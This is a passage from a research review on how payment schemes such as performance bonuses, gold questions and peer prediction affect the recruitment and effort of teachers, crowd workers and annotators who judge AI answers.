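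Even a recruitment effect of 0.04 matters more than it appears to, because teachers differ only modestly in how much they add to test scores. The researchers calculate that it would move a mid-ranked teacher from the fixed-contract markets above the 73rd percentile of that group. They estimated the effect at 0.08 using a simpler statistical method, which they had not chosen in advance as their main one.

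Any recruitment effect probably came from applicants' self-selection. The districts could not have identified any better recruits by ordinary screening, since neither the diploma results nor the marking task showed any advantage. The districts also appear to have hired in the same way under both advertisements, because a given diploma result gave applicants a similar chance of a job under each.

#### How the teachers changed their work

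Teachers' behaviour could plausibly explain the incentive effect. Recruits on the performance contract were present on 8 percentage points more of the inspection days, from a starting point of almost 90 percent, and inspectors scored their lessons 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale. They may have taught better only while an inspector was in the room. They were no more likely to have a lesson plan, although that also counted towards the bonus. The study tested only the five core subjects, so it can't show whether teachers neglected other things. Annotators who earn a bonus for accuracy on gold questions might similarly learn to recognise those questions and take less care with the rest.

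Four out of five recruits were still at their schools at the start of the second year, under either contract. Leaver and colleagues detected no retention effect, since they found no sign that the performance contract selectively drove out teachers by skill or generosity. The incentive effect may instead have grown because the teachers had gained a year of experience, as new teachers need time to settle in before extra effort shows up in test scores.

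They found no sign of a surprise effect either. Teachers who had applied for fixed pay and then got the performance contract were, if anything, the most favourable to performance pay of the four groups. But the interaction between advertised and experienced terms was −0.04, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.13. An equal surprise effect in both groups whose terms changed would lower the interaction by twice the size of that effect, so the interval does not rule out a surprise effect as large as 0.11, two thirds of the incentive effect. Such an effect would largely cancel out of the figures in the table.

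### Where recruitment mattered more

Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi found a different split between sorting and effort in *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay*, a study of about 7,000 teachers in 243 private schools in Pakistan. They combined teachers' own choices of contract with a randomised trial of performance pay. Once teachers could sort themselves between schools, the total effect on test scores was twice the effect on the teachers already in post, so sorting contributed as much as effort. Performance pay attracted both better teachers and teachers who responded more strongly to incentives, whereas the Rwandan data gave no evidence that it attracted more responsive teachers.

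An even larger recruitment effect appears in Dohmen and Falk's laboratory experiment with 360 students at the University of Bonn. The work was mental arithmetic, such as 7 × 89. Everyone first worked for five minutes at a piece rate of 10 points per correct answer, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's productivity under identical terms. Then came a choice for the next ten minutes. One option was a fixed 400 points (€6.80), which required only that the student stay in the room. The alternative depended on the session:

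- a piece rate of 10 points per answer;
- a contest against one other student, with 1,300 points for the winner and nothing for the loser;
- an equal share of what a two-person team earned at 10 points per answer.

Students who chose the piece rate solved 61 problems on average, and those in the same sessions who chose fixed pay solved 30. In the other sessions, the averages were 61 for students who chose the contest and 36 for those who chose fixed pay, and 58 for students who chose teams and 34 for those who chose fixed pay. Students who chose fixed pay were also slightly more likely to give a wrong answer to a problem of the same difficulty.

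The gap of 31 problems combines both effects, since the two groups differed both in how they were paid and in who had chosen that pay. The five-minute stage let Dohmen and Falk separate the effects, and they attribute most of the gap to more productive students choosing variable pay. Students could easily estimate which option would earn them more, because the piece rate paid better for anyone who solved more than 40 problems and they had all just seen how many they could solve in half the time. Incentives also played a part, since students on variable pay reported more effort, stress and exhaustion.

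Students' attitudes to risk, as well as their ability, influenced which pay scheme they chose. Those who disliked risk tended to avoid the piece rate and the contest. Women chose variable pay less often than men did, mostly because of differences in attitudes to risk and in speed at this task. Performance-based pay may therefore change who joins an annotation pool in ways that have little to do with accuracy, which matters if the pool is supposed to cover a range of views.

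#### Interviewers in Malawi

The study by Kim and colleagues is the closest of these to annotation, because the work was collecting data. An international charity needed interviewers for a census of a rural district in Malawi. It approached 440 young men who had recently left secondary school and randomly offered each of them one of two deals. One was an unpaid internship with a reference and the prospect of a regular job. The other was a temporary job with a lump sum and a performance bonus, but no prospects. Of the men who attended the first survey, 74 in each group accepted, or about 40 percent.

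After training, the charity gave a random half of each group the other group's reward as well, without telling them in advance. Four groups of 30 to 39 men then interviewed more than 21,500 households. The researchers measured how many interviews each man completed per day and what proportion of the entries contained errors.

Two of the groups now had both wages and career prospects, and differed only in which had recruited them. The men recruited by the internship performed better. Adding wages improved their work, while adding career prospects did little for the men who had come for the wage. The best performers were therefore those who had joined for career prospects and then also received wages. Background data did little to explain why the internship had drawn better workers, so, as in Rwanda, an employer could hardly have identified them from their applications.

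This result has three weaknesses. Eleven of the internship recruits failed or left the training and none of the wage recruits did, so part of the internship group's advantage could come from losing its weakest members before the work began. The two groups also ended up with identical rewards, but a different reward came as a surprise to each. If an unexpected wage inspires more gratitude than an unexpected job prospect, the internship recruits would have worked harder for that reason alone. Finally, the charity only added rewards, so no group was recruited with the internship and then worked for the wage alone. The experiment therefore measured the recruitment effect only among people who had both rewards.

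The recruitment effect of an offer also depends on the alternative. In Pakistan and Bonn, pay linked to performance drew better performers than fixed pay did. In Malawi, a wage with a performance bonus drew worse performers than an unpaid internship that might lead somewhere. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in rural Malawi, by Guiteras and Jack, in which workers sorted beans by hand for various piece rates. A higher rate made people sort more but did not attract more productive sorters.

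### Why the recruitment share differs

Performance-based pay can attract good workers only if they know that they are good. In *Output-Based Pay*, Lazear (2003) gives the example of a manager who knows whether a new line of business will be profitable and could earn W elsewhere. The owner offers W + bπ, where π is the profit. For any b above zero, the manager gains by accepting if π is positive and loses if it is negative. A tiny share of the profit is therefore enough to separate good projects from bad ones, although it would be far too small to make anyone work harder.

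The Bonn students knew their speed because they had just measured it. Brown and Andrabi found more sorting among teachers who had better information about their own quality. In Rwanda, many applicants were new to the job and could value the bonus only by guessing whether they would rank in the top fifth of their district. That may be why the advertisements sorted applicants by their attitude to money, which they knew, and hardly at all by measured skill.

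New annotators are probably more like the Rwandan teachers. They have not seen the guidelines, and on preference data they can't know how often their choices will match those of the reviewers who decide on the bonus. People who have done similar work for months, with regular scores, can judge this better. An organiser could also copy the sequence used in Bonn by paying everyone for a short trial, telling them their scores and then offering a choice between flat and performance-based pay.

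Sorting also requires that people have alternatives and can switch to them easily. In Brown and Andrabi's study, teachers who could change schools more easily sorted themselves more. Rwandan teachers had alternatives, since recent graduates earned nearly 30 percent more outside teaching, but each district held its own examination, and most applicants applied to only one district. The students in Bonn could switch with a click. Crowd workers can switch almost as easily, because they can leave one task for another at any time. Annotators at vendors and expert platforms may have to get through interviews, tests and unpaid training before they earn anything, so they will often stay with terms that do not suit them. Sorting should therefore be quicker on open platforms, but it can also drive good workers away, since a client who pays careful workers badly can lose them within the hour.

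The duration of the terms affects recruitment and incentive effects differently. The Rwandan study could only observe people who had already trained as teachers, and a permanent change in pay might alter who trains. Annotation projects may last only days or weeks, which is too short to influence anyone's choice of career. But developers recruit afresh for many of these projects, so the advertised terms can affect the whole pool at once, whereas Safelite had to wait for existing staff to leave. The incentive effect may have less time to develop in a short project. In Rwanda it was 0.06 in the first year, which could not be distinguished from zero, and most of the effect appeared later.

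Finally, performance-based pay attracts people who expect to do well on whatever the employer measures. At Safelite, the measure was close to what the company wanted. In annotation, it may be agreement with a reviewer or accuracy on a few dozen gold questions, and an excellent annotator can score badly on either by chance. Dohmen and Falk's results suggest that cautious people will avoid that risk. These people may include some of the most careful annotators, and a guaranteed minimum like Safelite's would give them less reason to stay away.

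## Online experiments that change the reward and keep the pool fixed

Incentive effects are easiest to isolate on crowd platforms, where hundreds of people will accept the same small task. Everyone sees the same description and advertised pay. After they accept, researchers randomly assign each person one of several rewards and reveal it. All the groups accepted the same offer, so if their work differs by more than chance would explain, the reward caused the difference.

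The result applies only to people who answered that offer. In the example of the volunteers and the crowd workers, an experiment on the crowd workers would measure their gain of 8 points but would not show that volunteers would gain only 2. It also would not show the effect of advertising the bonus, which may attract different people. The result also depends on people staying, and crowd workers assigned the worst terms can easily quit, so researchers usually check that similar numbers finish in every group.

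### More work, but not better work

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different fixed amounts per task and let them continue for as long as they liked. Workers with higher pay completed more tasks, but no more accurately. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, since a fixed rate per task rewards haste. Mason and Watts's explanation was that workers who were paid more also thought the task deserved more, so the higher rate did not seem generous to them.

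Higher pay can change a dataset's accuracy even if each annotator stays equally accurate, because it can change how many items each one labels. Suppose one annotator is right 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent. If each labels 100 items, the dataset is 80 percent accurate. If higher pay leads the weaker annotator to label 300 items while the stronger one still labels 100, accuracy falls to 75 percent.

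Later experiments tied pay to quality, with mixed results. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers, an approach that is also relevant when no answer is known to be right. Four of the schemes rewarded good answers or penalised bad ones, with answers judged either objectively or by agreement with other workers. Of these, only the penalty for disagreeing with others clearly improved accuracy. But the sum at stake was just 3 cents, on top of a base payment of 30 cents.

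Yin and colleagues tested whether larger bonuses improve performance. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, for 1 cent each plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good performance. Some workers had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and others had to find five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus made no detectable difference when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents gained 49 clicks on the second task relative to workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents found 0.76 fewer differences relative to those who stayed at 32. Yin and colleagues conclude that people treat the first bonus as the normal rate and respond to departures from it.

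This is a problem for anyone who estimates an incentive effect by following the same workers through a change in pay. Annotators who get a raise halfway through a project may respond to the raise itself rather than to the new rate. If so, people who join later at the higher rate would work no better than the original annotators did before the raise.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Yin and colleagues excluded nearly a fifth of participants because they could not correctly say whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same. A big change is easier to notice than a small one, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in different groups. Every group also received a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether even the 4-cent bonus helped.

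### The proofreading experiments

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, resolved much of the disagreement by varying the task, the size of the bonus and the conditions for earning it. In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each earned 50 cents for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling errors. After accepting the task, some workers learned that everyone would get an extra $1, and others that they would get $1 if they found at least 75 percent of the errors that other workers found. The rest heard nothing about a bonus.

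The researchers also told a random half of each group that they would receive the base payment if they found a single error. The other half had the usual Mechanical Turk terms, under which a client can reject poor work and pay nothing. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which future clients can see. This table shows the average number of errors found, relative to workers on the usual terms with no bonus:

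| | Usual terms | Base payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 for finding 75 percent | +1.3 | no clear change from usual terms |

The quality bonus helped, though the evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). More surprisingly, an extra $1 for everyone helped just as much. Because fewer than half of the workers earned the quality bonus, the average cost per worker was $0.97, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

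A second round of proofreading varied the terms of the bonus. A $1 bonus worked about equally well whether workers had to find 25 or 75 percent of the errors others found. Requiring 100 percent produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who needed 25 percent found 1.9 more errors than workers who needed exactly five, although 25 percent of 20 errors is also five. The first group did not know how many errors there were and may have aimed high to be safe. For annotation, this suggests setting the target relative to other people's work or to hidden gold questions, so that annotators don't know when they have done enough.

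The size of the bonus mattered too. Five cents made no visible difference, while each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found, and most of the benefit came before the bonus reached its maximum of $1. This pattern fits both earlier failures. Shaw and colleagues' bonus was a tenth of the base payment, probably too small to be worth any effort. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so it may already have produced most of the effort that money could.

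### Keeping self-selection out when workers know the pay

In their next experiment, Ho and colleagues wanted some workers to know about the higher pay before accepting the task and others to find out afterwards. This was harder to design because if they had posted the same task at two rates, most workers would have picked the better-paid version.

They solved this by recruiting people first. Workers earned 5 cents for agreeing to receive notices of future tasks. The researchers then randomly chose 800 of them and divided them into four groups of 200, each of which could see only its own version of the task. Workers had to say whether each of 20 pairs of images was identical, on one of four sets of terms:

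- 50 cents;
- $1.50, announced in advance;
- 50 cents, plus $1 that workers learned about only after accepting;
- 50 cents, plus $1 for getting at least 80 percent of the pairs right, announced in advance.

Both groups that were guaranteed the extra dollar did better than the 50-cent group, and the group offered the quality bonus did better than all three.

People could still ignore the notice, so some self-selection was possible. Similar numbers completed the task in each group, which is reassuring, but the quality bonus could have attracted some accurate workers and put off as many careless ones.

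### What workers believe about rejection

Standard economic theory does not explain why people who are certain of more money would work harder on a one-off task. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that the money does not feel certain. In their model, a worker chooses a level of quality, q, to maximise

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality q. Workers who don't know that a client intends to accept all work will behave as if a flat payment depended on quality.

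Suppose a proofreader would need at least 25 cents in extra expected pay to make careful work worth the effort. The proofreader thinks the client will accept careful work 95 percent of the time and careless work 75 percent of the time. With a base payment of 50 cents, taking care adds 20 percent of that, or 10 cents, to expected pay, which isn't enough. If the payment rises to $1.50, care adds 30 cents and becomes worthwhile. If the client instead guarantees payment, care adds nothing to expected pay, however high the payment is.

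Suppose the client keeps the 50-cent payment and adds a $1 quality bonus. The proofreader expects to win the bonus 60 percent of the time with careful work and 20 percent of the time with careless work, so it raises the reward for care by 40 cents, to 50 cents. A 5-cent bonus would add only 2 cents, too little to change how carefully the proofreader works.

The model may also explain why Mason and Watts found no improvement. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier experiments used easy tasks, or gave instructions that may have told workers how much was enough. Higher pay leads to little improvement if workers already expect the client to accept their work.

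A crowd worker on a flat rate can lose the payment and some reputation if the work is rejected, while a volunteer has no payment to lose. A comparison between an unpaid pool and a flat-rate pool may therefore include an incentive for quality that is not in the advertised terms. Promising to accept all work would protect annotators from unfair rejection, but in the proofreading experiment a similar promise lowered quality unless a quality bonus replaced the threat of rejection.

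### Which tasks respond to effort

Performance-based payment did not always help. Ho and colleagues asked 220 workers to transcribe two images of handwriting and offered some of them a $1 bonus for getting 90 percent of the words right. Accuracy was already 95.2 percent without the bonus, which left little room for improvement. On the harder image, the bonus raised accuracy only from 92.3 to 93.5 percent, a marginal result.

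In the fourth task, 400 workers transcribed ten short audio clips of speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got 75.4 percent of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve, yet bonuses for reaching 80, 85 or 90 percent made no clear difference. This is probably because listening harder does little to help people who can't make out a word.

Ho and colleagues argue that performance-based payment works on effort-responsive tasks, where more effort produces better work. To identify these tasks, they propose running a small pilot at a fixed rate before offering any bonus, and plotting the time each worker took against the quality of the work. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, and in image comparison with 0.17 more correct answers. Time and quality had no significant relationship in either transcription task.

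This evidence is correlational, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only four tasks. The plot compares different people, whereas effort-responsiveness is about whether the same person does better by trying harder. Conscientious workers may be slower and more accurate, which would produce an upward slope even if nobody could improve by slowing down. The plot could also hide a benefit from taking longer if experts are faster and more accurate than other workers. An organiser could get a firmer answer by making a random half of the pilot group spend at least a minute on each item. If that half is no more accurate than the other, a bonus that only slows people down is unlikely to help.

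### Does a surprise change how people work?

The image experiment also tested for a surprise effect, which is the main threat to a two-stage design. Workers who learned about the extra dollar after accepting the task did no better than workers who knew about the full $1.50 from the start.

Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, found the opposite on oDesk, a marketplace for longer freelance jobs. They invited 540 data-entry workers to spend four hours typing out CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to block bots. They offered some workers $3 an hour and others $4. A third group accepted $3 and then learned that the budget was bigger than expected and they would get $4. The researchers hired 266 people and analysed the work of 230, excluding those who stopped early or exceeded the time limit because of a technical fault.

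The $3 and $4 groups typed almost exactly the same number of words correctly. The group with the surprise raise typed 20 percent more, and its lead lasted through all four hours. The proportion of correct entries did not change, so the raise made workers faster but not more accurate.

Recruitment probably doesn't explain this result. Among workers with previous jobs on oDesk, 95 percent accepted, so the offers had almost no chance to attract different people, and the result also held within this group. An analyst could easily mistake it for a recruitment effect, because the people who were promised $4 and the people who unexpectedly got $4 worked for the same pay but had answered different offers. In a two-stage experiment, the gap between two such groups counts as a recruitment effect, so the analyst would conclude that an offer of $3 attracts people who are 20 percent more productive than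 an offer of $4 does.

Ho and colleagues may have found no similar effect because their task took under nine minutes on average, or because they scored accuracy, which did not change on oDesk either. They also could not rule out a small effect. The earlier studies that Gilchrist and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, a surprise raise had an effect for only the first few hours, and several experiments with students found little or no effect, but tree planters responded to an unexpected one-day gift.

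A two-stage experiment is therefore probably least affected by surprise when the tasks are short and the researchers score accuracy. When they score output over several hours, surprise could have as large an effect as the ones they want to measure. They can check for this by recruiting a panel in advance, as Ho and colleagues did, and promising everyone the same final pay, but telling a random half about it before they accept the task and the rest after they accept. If nearly everyone accepts, any difference between the halves comes from the surprise.

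### Checking an AI system's suggestions

Annotators increasingly start from an AI system's suggestion, which makes it easy to avoid effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people on Prolific checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each saw ten figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, and had to mark them as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Just before the task, a random half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10 percent would receive an extra £0.75.

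The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it was very small. A participant with an average chance of reaching the top 10 percent could expect 7.5 pence from it, less than 4 percent of the £1.95 that everyone received. The null result is therefore weak evidence that larger bonuses that more people can win would also have no effect.

Lack of knowledge probably limited performance too. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, so the task would have failed Ho and colleagues' pilot test. However, when Beck and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and the experimental conditions, people who took longer were more accurate. Whether a task appears to reward effort with accuracy can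 therefore depend on how the same data are analyzed.

Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographic characteristics did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical among them were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This is weak evidence for recruiting sceptics, because attitudes can't be randomly assigned and sceptics may differ in other ways. The mix of suggestions also favoured them. Four of the seven that counted towards the score were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57 percent and accepting everything 43 percent. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would lower their accuracy far more if the AI system were right 95 percent of the time.

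#### Paying people to think for themselves

A bonus for accuracy doesn't necessarily make people check an AI system's suggestions, because accepting them may be the most profitable choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong answer costs β and working out an answer takes effort worth λ, a rational annotator accepts the suggestion whenever

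P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

where the two probabilities are the chances that the AI system and the unaided annotator are right. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, there is no penalty and the effort is worth 1.2 pence. The last term is then 0.2. An annotator who would be right 60 percent of the time should accept a suggestion that has only a 50 percent chance of being right, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. A bonus of λ / P(human), here 2 pence, for correct answers that people work out themselves would remove the distortion.

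Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI system's help. They randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment rules, all with the same maximum payout:

- 6 pence for any correct answer;
- 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image without accepting the suggestion;
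- 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving it independently, but only on images where the AI system had low confidence.

People on the first rule accepted half of the suggestions outright. The general bonus cut this to 13 percent and the targeted bonus to 20 percent, differences far too large to be chance. But people who chose to solve an image did not always work independently. They had already seen the suggestion when they made that choice, and under the general bonus they often submitted the AI system's answer anyway.

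Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3 percent under the first rule, 63.2 percent with the general bonus and 65.3 percent with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both changes as highly significant, in an analysis that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, neither change would be statistically significant. The targeted bonus had a larger effect on images where people tend to beat the AI system, raising accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent, but this difference would not be significant in an ordinary comparison either.

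*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also suggests that money changes how much people rely on AI more readily than it changes what they know. Participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. The stakes made their answers more accurate when advice was available, but had no effect on accuracy when it was not. Evidence can make up for some missing knowledge, at least at first. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Prolific workers check facts in AI-written sentences. Seeing the search results and quotations an AI system had found raised the workers' accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent on the sentences about which the system was least confident. In a later round, the same help made no clear difference. By then, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1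 to 82.7 percent. The researchers attributed this rise to practice, but the rounds drew on a shared pool rather than a fixed group, so some of the gain could reflect which workers came back.

Differences in pay also make it hard to compare studies of AI assistance. In *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on people making decisions with AI help, 47 of 88 papers reported both base pay and a bonus, and the other 41 reported only base pay. When participants in a study without a bonus accept bad advice, they may trust the AI system too much, or they may have had nothing to gain from checking.

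### When a bonus is likely to help

A bonus for accuracy is most likely to help when annotators could do better by trying harder but have little reason to. For example, they could read two long answers in full instead of skimming them, or open the sources an answer cites. But an annotator who doesn't know tax law will not learn it in time to judge tax advice better, even for a bonus.

The bonus also has to compensate annotators for the extra time that careful work takes. Suppose that comparing two answers properly takes four minutes longer than skimming them, and that the annotator values this time at $15 an hour, or $1 for the four minutes. If careful annotators win the bonus 60 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent, care raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $2.50. With a better measure of quality, careful annotators might win 90 percent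 of the time and careless ones 10 percent, and the bonus would only need to exceed $1.25. Better gold questions can therefore save more money than they cost. For preference comparisons with no known right answer, the organiser needs another way to distinguish careful from careless work.

An organiser who can't tell whether effort or knowledge is the problem can offer a large, attainable bonus to a random half of the current annotators for a few days. If their accuracy doesn't improve, the money is probably better spent on training, clearer guidelines or different people.

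## Payment models for preference judgments with no known right answer

The proofreading and image experiments could reward accuracy because each item had a correct answer. Comparisons of AI answers often have none. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, distinguish objective questions, which have one correct answer, from purely subjective ones, where every answer is correct. Partially subjective questions fall in between, with several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one. Comparisons can be any of these three types. Choosing between two poems is a matter of taste, but legal advice that cites an invented law is worse than advice that cites a real one.

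If 60 percent of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B, two careful readers will make the same choice only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Someone who flips a coin will match either of them 50 percent of the time, so a bonus for agreeing with an expert would mostly reward luck. Two papers from 2025, which share four authors, use economic theory to look for a better basis for payment.

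### Measuring care when tastes differ

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a fraction η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. When careful, the annotator chooses as a random member of the population would. The company can't see η and has to estimate it.

One way is to have an expert judge some of the same items. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

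(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear the items are to both of them. For a single item, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert prefer A. If both are 60 percent, c is 0.04. If both are 95 percent, c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90 percent of the time.

The other way is to check the annotator's consistency on repeated items. The formula is the same, except that 1 − δ replaces c, where δ/2 is the probability that a careful annotator makes a different choice the second time. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95 percent of their choices, and one who chooses at random repeats 50 percent.

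The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the coefficient of η. An expert who checks items with c = 0.04 would therefore need about 500 times as many checks as a self-consistency test with δ = 0.1. Using real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated how well even an ideal expert test could detect carelessness. On three of the four datasets, the test needed 100 to 500 checked items per annotator to reach a reasonable error level. For an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company could just as reasonably hire them to do the labelling.

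Self-consistency looks much better in this comparison partly because the model uses the same δ for every item. Even a careful person who finds two answers almost equally good could easily choose differently next time. Self-consistency may therefore lose some of its advantage on close comparisons, where expert checks work worst. The model also assumes that careless people choose at random, but once people are paid for consistency, the easiest strategy is to follow a simple rule such as picking the longer answer.

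### Turning the measurement into pay

Both papers use a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal, here the company) pays another (the agent, here the annotator) for work it can't fully observe. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then chooses how careful to be. The annotator's benefit is the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, and each further increase in care costs at least as much as the one before. The company's benefit is the value of the data minus the pay. It looks for the rule that serves it best under two constraints:

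- The participation constraint requires that the annotator expects to be at least as well off as they would be if they refused the work.
- The incentive constraint requires that the level of care the company is counting on is the one the annotator would choose for their own benefit.

The benchmark is a company that can see η directly and pay for it. A real company does worse, because luck partly determines the results of its checks, and annotators who dislike risk want compensation for uncertain pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves how fast this loss shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows. With a fixed bonus for passing a test, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no payment rule can achieve a faster rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter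 of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44 percent with a bonus. These rates hold for large n and don't show how big the loss is.

An annotator who cared only about average pay would need no compensation for risk, and in theory a single check would be enough. But the amount of pay that depended on it could be absurdly large. Suppose taking care over a batch of items takes the annotator two extra hours, worth $30. With c = 0.04, full care raises the chance of passing an expert check from 50 to 52 percent, so passing would have to pay $1,500 more than failing. With a self-consistency check and δ = 0.1, the difference would be $67.

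### A bonus for passing gold questions

The second paper, by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extends the analysis to other ways of modeling an annotator's care. In one version, the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the difference between the two answers' scores is multiplied by a commitment level θ between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher, a fully committed annotator (θ = 1) picks it 73 percent of the time, one with θ = 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time, and one with θ = 0 picks it 50 percent of the time.

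The company estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the annotator's answers to the n monitored items most probable. It pays the bonus if the estimate passes a set threshold. The loss again shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Ordinary statistical tests improve much faster with more data, but they rely on the quantity they measure being fixed. Here, the annotator knows about the test and adjusts to it.

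A small example shows how. Suppose a careful annotator gets 90 percent of gold questions right and a coin-flipper 50 percent, and that the pass mark is 80 percent. The chances of passing are:

| Share of items judged carefully | 20 gold questions, 16 to pass | 100 gold questions, 80 to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 96% | 99.9% |
| 90 percent | 86% | 96% |
| 70 percent | 54% | 37% |
| None | 0.6% | almost 0 |

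Suppose the bonus is $40 and full care costs the annotator $30, with partial care costing proportionally less. With 20 gold questions, an annotator who is always careful gains $8.30 on average, and one who is careful 90 percent of the time gains $7.50. With 100 questions, they gain $10.00 and $11.60. The longer test better distinguishes both annotators from someone who answers at random, but it also makes slightly less than full care more profitable. The company can make full care the best choice again by raising the pass mark to 86, but then 7 percent of fully careful annotators miss the bonus through bad luck.

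Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for a good gold question. It should have an answer nearly everyone would accept, because otherwise a failure may only reflect a different opinion. It should also look like the rest of the work, so annotators can't save their effort for the gold questions. The researchers suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

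To find such questions, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where it predicts people's preferred answer with the most confidence. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded choice for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence. They recommend that experts then review the selection.

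The two criteria conflict. If the gold questions are the clearest pairs, annotators may notice that only clear pairs affect their pay and skim the close ones. There is also some circularity, because the reward model learned from earlier annotators, and anyone who judges pairs differently from them is more likely to fail.

### Paying annotators by comparing them with each other

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their reports relate statistically to other people's, so it needs neither experts nor gold questions. The simplest rule, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, scores people by how often they give the same answer as someone else. But everyone can earn the maximum under this rule by always choosing the first answer.

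*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) corrected this by subtracting the agreement expected even between answers to unrelated items. An annotator earns a point for matching another annotator on an item they both judged, and loses a point if their answers to two different items match. In an example from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), two honest annotators both choose the first option on 40 percent of shared items and both choose the second on 30 percent, so they match on 70 percent. Each chooses the first option 55 percent of the time overall, so their answers to unrelated items match 50.5 percent of the time. Their average payment is the difference, 0.195 points. The average payment would be zero if both always chose the first option (1 − 1) or both flipped coins (0.5 − 0.5).

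Honest effort can therefore be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. An annotator who looks at an item and prefers the first option knows that an honest partner will choose it with probability 73 percent, above the usual 55 percent. Reporting that preference therefore earns more on average than misreporting it, and if each point is worth enough money, the extra earnings from looking at the item rather than guessing outweigh the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays any annotator more than the one with full effort and honesty.

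But uninformative equilibria remain. If everyone else flips coins, studying the item doesn't help an annotator predict their answers. Careful work then takes effort without raising the annotator's expected pay, so the best response is to flip a coin too. As Shnayder and colleagues explain, every mechanism that asks people only for their answers has an equilibrium of this kind. A good design can make it pay poorly but can't remove it. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) adds that, for a large class of mechanisms, honesty can't pay more than certain schemes in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think.

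A more realistic danger is that annotators share a shortcut. Suppose both always pick the longer answer, which comes first half the time. They match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 points, over twice as much as the honest pair. To counter this, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, propose comparing a random fraction of reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying for the rest unconditionally. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using the trusted evaluator less. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at scale. For preference data, the bigger problem is that trusted evaluators also disagree.

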